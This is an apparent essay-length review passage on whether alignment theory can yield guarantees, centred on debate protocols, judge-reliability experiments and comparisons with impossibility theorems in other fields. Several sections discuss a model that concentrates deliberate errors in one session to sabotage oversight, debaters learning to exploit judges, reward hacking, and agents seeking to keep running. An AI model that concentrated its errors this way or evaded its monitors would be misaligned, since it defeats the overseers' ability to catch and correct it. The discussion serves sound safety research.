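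Showing that debate gives correct answers requires more than a sound protocol. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal but impractical process that would write out every argument and counterargument and have a judge assess each line. A protocol theorem can show that debate gives the same answers as this process, but not that those answers are true. People may know some truths, such as which experiment is most promising, from long experience and struggle to defend them step by step. A false argument might also use a word in different senses in different parts, and a judge who sees only one part would not notice.

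Buhl and colleagues propose keeping the error rate low during deployment by running debate on every answer and action and regularly retraining the system on the results. This limits how far its behavior can drift, provided a few errors before the next round of training do little damage.

### Errors that a model chooses

Whether a small error rate is tolerable depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per session, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in one session. If the errors are random, the chance of ten or more in a session is about one in nine million. An agent that behaves perfectly for nine sessions and takes ten bad actions in the next has the same average error rate, but its sabotage succeeds in one session out of ten.

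A model that makes errors deliberately can choose the ones that matter most. UK AISI notes that most real computations have at least one fragile point, such as the initial interpretation of a question, where a mistake ruins everything that follows. Its researchers expect that ruling out deliberate mistakes requires less stability than ruling out all mistakes, but they have not yet proved a theorem showing this.

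Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error has the worst possible effect, and rely on the setting to limit the damage. Resetting the data center makes it harder for the agent to spread a plan over several sessions, although copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating. A separately trained checker also debates each report several times, and developers use the report only if it passes every time. Where a single error could be disastrous, retraining would come too late and the argument would fail. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the whole case is not strong with current techniques.

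Holland, Zhu and Xue point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that even if every verdict is correct, a debater can shape what the judge believes about other matters by choosing which true statements to make.

### How reliable the judges are

Theorems about debate assume that the judge is reliable, so evidence of that reliability has to come from experiments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterward. About half started with a mistaken general view of the topic, which let the researchers see whether debate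 corrected some judges while misleading others. The researchers collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from AI models.

Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The comparison favors debate, but guessing would give 50%, and the percentages are consistent with a group of only 92 people, too few to be confident that debate brought them above chance. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

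Weaker AI judges did not benefit reliably. When the judges were assigned no beliefs beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. No method of combining AI judges significantly improved a group's accuracy. In panels of similar AI judges, those in a correct minority abandoned their answers more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. This is a problem for the safety case, which uses an AI simulation of human judgment to decide debates.

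These judges assessed whole debates, while under the October protocol they would assess only the smallest parts, which should be easier. Even an accuracy of 57.6% would be usable if it applied to every question and people's mistakes were independent, because a majority of 200 people would then be right about 98% of the time. But people often share misconceptions, and the majority is probably wrong on some questions.

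During training, a single wrong verdict from the judge can lead to many mistakes by the learner. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each attempt, its long-run error rate can approach the share of those answers that are wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that debate can be much more sensitive to wrong verdicts. On some problems that a learner could master after 20 mistakes with a perfect judge, 1,000 wrong verdicts lead to around 20,000 mistakes, ignoring a constant factor. Over 100,000 debates, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time would then produce a learner who is wrong 20% of the time. This is a worst case, but it means developers cannot assume a trained debater will be about as reliable as its judge.

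Experiments that train models through debate have had mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues (2026) found less reward hacking after debate training than after standard training on AI feedback.

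### Which older theorem is the better parallel

An optimist could argue that debate theory is about where quantum error correction was shortly before the threshold theorem. In both fields, researchers first found that errors hidden among many parts defeated the obvious method, then found ways to arrange the parts that control errors. Wide majorities correct random mistakes. If 66 of 99 parts support a conclusion and each judgment has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than once in 1,000 times. Errors therefore shrink from one level to the next, as they do in nested quantum codes. Shor's 1996 scheme also tolerated less error as computations grew, and other researchers fixed this within about a year.

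A feasibility proof can also come long before the technology. Aaronson's *Staggering toward quantum fault-tolerance* describes an experiment that used up to 280 physical qubits to simulate up to 48 encoded ones. A team from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra announced it in 2023, more than 25 years after the threshold theorem.

But during those years engineers knew which error rate they had to reduce. Debate has no equivalent target, because ρ describes an argument and not the system that produces it. Debate also scales worse than Shor's scheme, whose tolerated error fell only as a power of a logarithm, since in the majority example the tolerated share of shared mistakes falls as a power of the number of questions. Debate theory therefore still lacks an equivalent of the threshold theorem.

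Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, was more pessimistic in an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that nobody can currently prove that scalable oversight would work even "in a toy setting", and that none of the methods in use is certain to work at scale. He has in mind a model whose superhuman heuristics produce answers it cannot fully explain. Such a model might find plenty of evidence for a false claim but miss the decisive evidence against it. Irving thinks this could defeat any current method of scalable oversight, including amplification.

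The October theorem partly answers Irving. It is a proof in a toy setting, and Bob can sample the evidence for a claim instead of having to find evidence against it. If Alice knows something that she cannot break into stable parts, she loses the debate, and people miss a true answer but do not accept a false one. But one-sided evidence still wins if the rule for combining answers accepts a list that omits the counterevidence. The theorem assumes that this never happens, while in Irving's scenario it is the main danger. Irving had already co-written the prover-estimator theorem, which relies on a similar stability condition, so he presumably meant a proof that does not need such a condition.

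Li and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper does not change Irving's assessment that current models' accuracy decays after a couple of turns of adversarial argument. Trained systems have therefore not yet been tested in debates deep enough for ρᵈ to become large.

Another view is that the closer parallel is IP = PSPACE, the theorem about a weak verifier questioning a single powerful prover. Interactive proofs and debate both involve someone who may be trying to deceive, whereas noise is not deliberate. IP = PSPACE also shows what is possible in principle, without guaranteeing an efficient prover. Practical methods for checking computations came later, and Guan and colleagues note that blockchains now use them.

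This parallel describes the opponent better, but it fails for the judge because the proof of IP = PSPACE does not apply to human judgment. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models the verifier as an algorithm and says that an actual person would need a separate formal treatment.

Lechner and colleagues raise a different objection. They doubt that any physical machine will solve the hardest problems in NP, let alone PSPACE, and expect AI systems to outperform people largely because of facts the systems have learned. An interactive proof can show that a calculation is correct, but a judge who doubts a learned fact needs evidence about the world. In debate, the judge has to get that evidence from the smallest parts of the argument, and the theorems assume that people judge those parts correctly.

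## Why possibility results are rarer

The gap between debate theory and the threshold theorem fits a wider impression that alignment theory produces mostly negative results. This is hard to check because no published survey appears to count both kinds of theorem. Brcic and Yampolskiy list 44 negative results. The nearest positive counterpart, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), is a survey of language model post-training. It gives no count, but notes that work on learning people's preferences has stronger formal guarantees than many studies of social interaction or long-term change.

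The 44 entries contain far fewer than 44 separate ideas. Some are general theorems from logic, control theory or economics, such as Rice's and Arrow's. Brcic and Yampolskiy also describe eleven results that earlier researchers developed for AI safety, and seven of those apply an older theorem or copy its proof method.

| Older result | What AI safety researchers derived from it |
|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Nobody can contain every superintelligence, or verify every program or agent |
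| Gödel's and Tarski's theorems on the limits of proof and of defining truth | Some AI decisions have no fully accurate explanation that people can follow, people cannot completely understand every accurate explanation, and perfect control by explicit commands is impossible |
| No-free-lunch theorems, which state that all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible problems | Without further assumptions, an agent cannot overcome errors in its reward signal |
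| Impossibility theorems about voting and population ethics | No single objective meets every reasonable ethical condition |

The borrowed proofs sometimes apply to more than AI. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the proof about perfect control would also show that people cannot control themselves. Researchers still borrow such results, and Gumbau Mezquita built his 2026 theorem on work by Gödel, Rice and Trakhtenbrot.

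Researchers have also proved a number of positive theorems, including guarantees for interruptible learners, pessimistic agents, ranked utilities and several forms of debate. But alignment theory lacks feasibility proofs, so the imbalance to explain is mostly how seldom guarantees apply to real systems.

### No agreed target

To prove that no system of some kind is aligned, it is enough to show that none can meet one condition that alignment requires. The shutdown theorems, for example, concern only whether an agent leaves its off switch alone. A guarantee of alignment requires a set of conditions that are sufficient together, and researchers have not agreed on such a set.

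Großmann gives three reasons to doubt that they will. People disagree about what the target should be. Even if they agreed, it would be hard to find out what they want and what an action will cause. The target also changes, partly because AI systems influence the values by which people judge them. In one of his examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work looks harmless, but it could become dangerous if a new pathogen turned out to rely on a closely related kind of binding. A definition of alignment based on consequences would have to account for facts that nobody knows yet.

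But a guarantee can cover only part of what people value. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved actions. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given catastrophe, even if nobody has described the catastrophe to it.

Großmann doubts that such guarantees can be combined, because agents that each meet a standard may still fail as a group. He cites an experiment in which organizations of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He grants that no study of this kind has shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The missing target explains why nobody has proved that a system is "aligned", but not why guarantees of narrower properties, such as never disabling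 an off switch, are also rare for trained systems.

### Ideal agents and real ones

Negative results may also apply more widely than positive ones. Nayebi proved a lower bound on communication for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, and argues that agreement will be at least as hard for real agents. If no agent in a large class can do something, no agent in a smaller class within it can either. Positive theorems do not carry over in this way, so a proof that a perfect debater can win with the truth does not show that a trained one can.

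This argument works when the ideal agent is simply more capable than a real one, but it fails when the ideal agent has a trait that real agents may lack. For example, Thornley's second and third shutdown theorems assume complete preferences, and he proposes training agents whose preferences are incomplete. The argument also fails when a theorem, like Nayebi's, assumes the worst possible objectives, since real objectives may be easier to agree on.

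A theorem about helpfulness and harm shows both the strength and the weakness of the argument. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused to help. When they said instead that a coworker might do this to them, it listed the tactics to watch for, which an attacker could use just as well. They then asked whether a cleverer answer could help only the defender.

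In one model, a defender divides patrols of different strengths between two sites. An attacker with half the patrols' total strength picks one site, and the stronger side wins there. A coin flip settles a tie at the left site, and the defender wins a tie at the right one. If some division makes the two groups equal in strength, the attacker should choose the left site two thirds of the time. Otherwise, he should choose it half the time. Finding out whether an equal division exists is NP-hard, so both sides may be unable to do it unaided.

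Suppose an AI system with unlimited computing power publishes the defender's best plan. The plan uses an equal division whenever one exists, so the attacker can learn from it how often to choose each site. Mattsson and colleagues prove that if both players can read the advice, an AI system that fully helps the defender in every such game also fully helps the attacker in every one.

The theorem allows the AI system unlimited computing power, so a weaker system could not avoid the result either. But the theorem also assumes that everyone gets the same advice, and a company can change that. Mattsson and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have at first given some frontier models only to approved users. An AI system could also ask follow-up questions that a real victim could answer more easily than an attacker could, although a patient attacker could learn to fake the answers. A third option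 is to give everyone less precise advice, which would help honest users less. Mattsson and colleagues say that one use of an impossibility theorem is to let designers go through its conditions and decide which to give up.

The same paper contains a small possibility result. Four situations are equally likely, and only the AI system knows which one holds. In two of them the outcome depends only on the defender's choice, and in the other two only on the attacker's. The defender wins half the time whether the AI system publishes everything or nothing. If it publishes the situation only when the defender's choice matters, the defender wins three quarters of the time.

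### An opponent that plans

Engineers can often treat failures as random and prove that they are rare. But an AI system with its own goals might look for a case that the proof left out, so a guarantee about its behavior has to hold in the worst case. This makes possibility results harder to prove and impossibility results easier, because a single bad case is enough to refute a general guarantee.

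No one knows whether alignment has this character. Irving describes two possible worlds, Adversaria and Basinland. In Adversaria, alignment is a security problem because training produces capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant. One weak point can be fatal, and a partial solution gives false confidence. In Basinland, alignment is difficult, but nothing is working against the developers. Training tends to settle models into one of several stable patterns of behavior, called basins of attraction. If a model starts close enough to a good pattern, further training and help from other AI systems will move it into that pattern. Partial solutions can then work together, and small mistakes do little damage.

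A simple calculation shows what a basin is. Suppose each model supervises the training of the next, and a share x of bad judgments in one model becomes 3x² − 2x³ in its successor, as in von Neumann's vote of three. A share of 40% then falls to 35%, 28% and 20% over three generations, while a share of 60% rises to 65%, 72% and 80%. The basin consists of all shares below 50%, and developers would only have to start within it. A theorem of this kind would resemble the threshold theorem, but nobody has measured how errors pass from one generation of real models to the next.

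In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that a training method might also have no good basin, in which case enough training would always end badly. He compared training under weak supervision to training a Go program against a single opponent of fixed strength. The program learns tricks that beat this opponent and then loses badly to a strong player.

Cryptographers also face a planning opponent and have proved many positive results, so the opponent cannot be the whole explanation. They start from a problem that is easy to set up and apparently hard to solve, such as factoring a large number, and give the honest user a secret that the attacker lacks. They prove that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve the hard problem. People overseeing a more capable AI system need a comparable advantage. The protocols for debate and interactive proofs supply a few, such as checks at random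 places and the ability to restore the system to an earlier state. Positive theorems against an opponent are therefore possible, but each depends on the overseers keeping their advantage.

### What training produces

A guarantee about a trained network requires an assumption about what training does, whereas many negative theorems need none because they cover all programs or all agents of some type. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) acknowledges that no unified framework explains why or how networks learn, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. Developers found most of their training methods by trial and error. The paper argues that a theory is nevertheless emerging, and that it will describe learning much as mechanics describes motion. Part of its evidence is that researchers can fully solve some simplified cases, such as deep linear networks. These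 can compute only linear functions, however many layers they have, so they are much simpler than the networks in use.

Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example of what such a theory would need to predict. Around 2022, Google DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions, and it became fairly good at avoiding racist statements. The team then trained it to write poetry. It still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote racist poems.

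A guarantee may not need this much detail. The threshold theorem uses only the rate at which qubits fail, without explaining why a particular one does. Irving hopes for something similar in alignment, since engineers can describe a steel beam without modeling its atoms. But a gate's error rate in a small circuit is a good guide to its error rate in a large one, whereas Sparrow's record on factual questions was a poor guide to its poems. Even a theory that ignores the details of networks would have to establish which measurements carry over to new situations.

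### Few people and cheap corollaries

The shortage of guarantees may also reflect how little theoretical work people have done. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving said AI companies do hardly any theory. He thinks they trust experiments because experiments have worked for decades, but that experiments may not show what happens once systems surpass people. He estimates that alignment research is at most 25 years old and that researchers have spent most of that time on only a couple of approaches. He therefore thinks important results may still be easy to find, especially if they depend more on good definitions than on deep mathematics.

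Possibility results probably take more work to prove than impossibility results. The field's small size alone cannot explain the imbalance, because a small field should produce few theorems of either kind. Rice's theorem often gives a one-page proof that no procedure can detect some new kind of bad behavior in every program. Proving the threshold theorem, a possibility result in quantum computing, required quantum codes, a way to stop errors from spreading during repairs, and a construction that nests one code inside another.

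Irving expects automation to help. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, which gives AI systems a clear signal to train on, so theory may be easier to automate than experiments. Resolution, the research organization he cofounded, plans to have AI systems develop conjectures, prove them and look for counterexamples while people concentrate on definitions.

Automation could just as easily produce more negative results. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that researchers had already automated the search for impossibility theorems about collective choice. Yao used language models to help develop the proofs in *The Alignment Trap*. A proof checker would not have caught that paper's main weakness, which is in the conclusions Yao draws from the theorems. Irving agrees that automating experiments on current models does not automate the work of modeling where alignment methods will fail. That work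 matters more for guarantees, because a badly chosen definition can make a guarantee worthless even if the proof is correct.

### The opposite imbalance in complexity theory

Complexity theorists have the opposite problem from alignment theorists, with plenty of algorithms and few lower bounds. One algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easy, but a proof that it is hard has to rule out every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. In 1949 Claude Shannon proved by counting that almost every yes-or-no function of n bits needs an exponentially large circuit. Yet for decades nobody could prove that any particular problem in NP needs a general circuit of more than a few times n gates.

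Some of the most famous theorems in complexity theory explain why no one has proved that P ≠ NP. They identify three obstacles, called relativization, algebrization and natural proofs, each of which rules out a whole family of proof methods. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he wants alignment researchers to celebrate obstacles in the same way, because an obstacle can guide the search for a method that works or give a reason to slow down.

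Negative results are easier to find in alignment theory largely because its questions are broad. Many of its theorems are about a single checker that must work for all programs, or an observer who sees only behavior. Similarly, complexity theorists find lower bounds easy to prove when an algorithm can only query a black box, as in the election auditor example, but hard to prove for specific problems in which nothing is hidden.

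No undecidability theorem can hold for a single trained network, because either a program that prints "safe" or one that prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. People may still have no way to tell which program is right, and theorems about all systems do not settle whether they can find a proof for a particular one.

### Possibility results that followed no-go theorems

In several fields, an impossibility result led researchers to a goal they could reach. One example is consensus, the problem of getting computers to agree on a value, such as the next entry in a shared database, even if some of them crash. In 1983 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash. The other computers cannot tell a crashed machine from a slow one, so they risk contradicting a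 slow machine if they go ahead without it, or waiting forever for one that has crashed.

Michael Ben-Or found a way around this theorem in the same year by letting undecided computers flip coins. With probability 1, they eventually agree. When five computers flip at once, all five coins match one time in 16, so agreement rarely takes long. For 50 computers, the chance is about one in 560 trillion. Later protocols avoided this problem by having the computers share a coin.

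Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer dropped a different assumption, supposing that message delays have a limit from some unknown moment on. Their procedures never let two working computers decide differently, and they reach a decision once the limit holds, provided that fewer than half the computers crash. Both solutions keep most of what people wanted from consensus. Ben-Or's also fits Brcic and Yampolskiy's view that probabilistic guarantees remain possible for AI where logic rules out certainty.

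Program obfuscation, which aims to scramble a program so that it still works but does not reveal how, took longer. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can hide everything about every program except what users could learn by running it. Roughly, they designed programs that output a secret when given working code for themselves as input. Someone who can only run such a program has no code to give it, but someone with a scrambled copy can use that copy as the input and learn the secret.

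Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled copy came from. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this under assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded. The weaker goal is enough to build many cryptographic tools, but their construction was far too slow to use, so it would fail the overhead test for a feasibility proof.

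These examples are encouraging partly because they are the cases in which a positive result followed the negative one. Other problems remain unsolvable, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. The delay between the negative and the positive result also ranged from months to 19 years, so history is a poor basis for predicting when alignment theory might get a positive result of its own.

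### Arrow, Sen and uncertain objectives

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that combine individual rankings into one group ranking. He requires the rule to work for any set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and not simply copy one person's ranking. Majority voting fails because its results can form a cycle. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

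In his 1998 Nobel lecture, Amartya Sen argued that possibility and impossibility results naturally lie close together. Each added condition excludes some rules. If many rules remain, the choice between them is unsettled, and if none remains, the result is an impossibility theorem. Conditions that leave exactly one rule are therefore only a step away from impossibility. With two options, for example, majority voting is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and responds properly to every changed vote. With three or more options, Arrow's theorem applies. Sen preferred to avoid impossibility by giving the rule more information, such as how well off each person would be under each option.

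On this view, an impossibility theorem next to a proposed guarantee is not in itself a bad sign. In Mattsson and colleagues' two results about publishing advice, for example, full help for the defender is impossible in one model, but selective help works in another.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that Arrow's theorem may not constrain AI systems. They might be able to compare how much different people would gain or lose, and they might not have to worry about people misreporting their preferences. (The second worry belongs to a related theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite.) Eckersley is more concerned about population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. In one theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, four plausible principles lead in a circle:

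1. Take a population of very happy people. Making them all happier and adding people whose lives are barely worth living does not make things worse.
2. If enough people were added, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, at a level only slightly above that of the worst off.
3. An equal population of the same size with slightly higher welfare is better.
4. Lives in that population are still barely worth living, so the original very happy population is at least as good.

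Together these steps make the original population better than itself, so any complete and consistent ranking of outcomes must break at least one of the four principles. Eckersley proposes giving an AI system an uncertain ranking instead. The probabilities of breaking each principle must then add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle of n steps, at least one must be 1/n or more. Eckersley suggests that such a system could act when one option is clearly the most likely to be best and otherwise ask for supervision. The system could also leave some comparisons undecided, without giving them probabilities. It must then leave at least two undecided, because deciding any three would settle the fourth.

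Eckersley proves the minimum uncertainty, but its benefit for safety is a conjecture. He suggests that powerful agents with open-ended objectives that contain no uncertainty will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will do so only to those who threaten a wide range of objectives. In the off-switch game, an agent stops deferring once it has learned enough about what people want. Eckersley's proposal has an advantage here, because more data would not remove uncertainty that comes from a conflict between principles. But the theorem guarantees uncertainty only about the comparisons in the circle, so an agent could be uncertain about population ethics and still be sure that it has to keep running to act on any answer.
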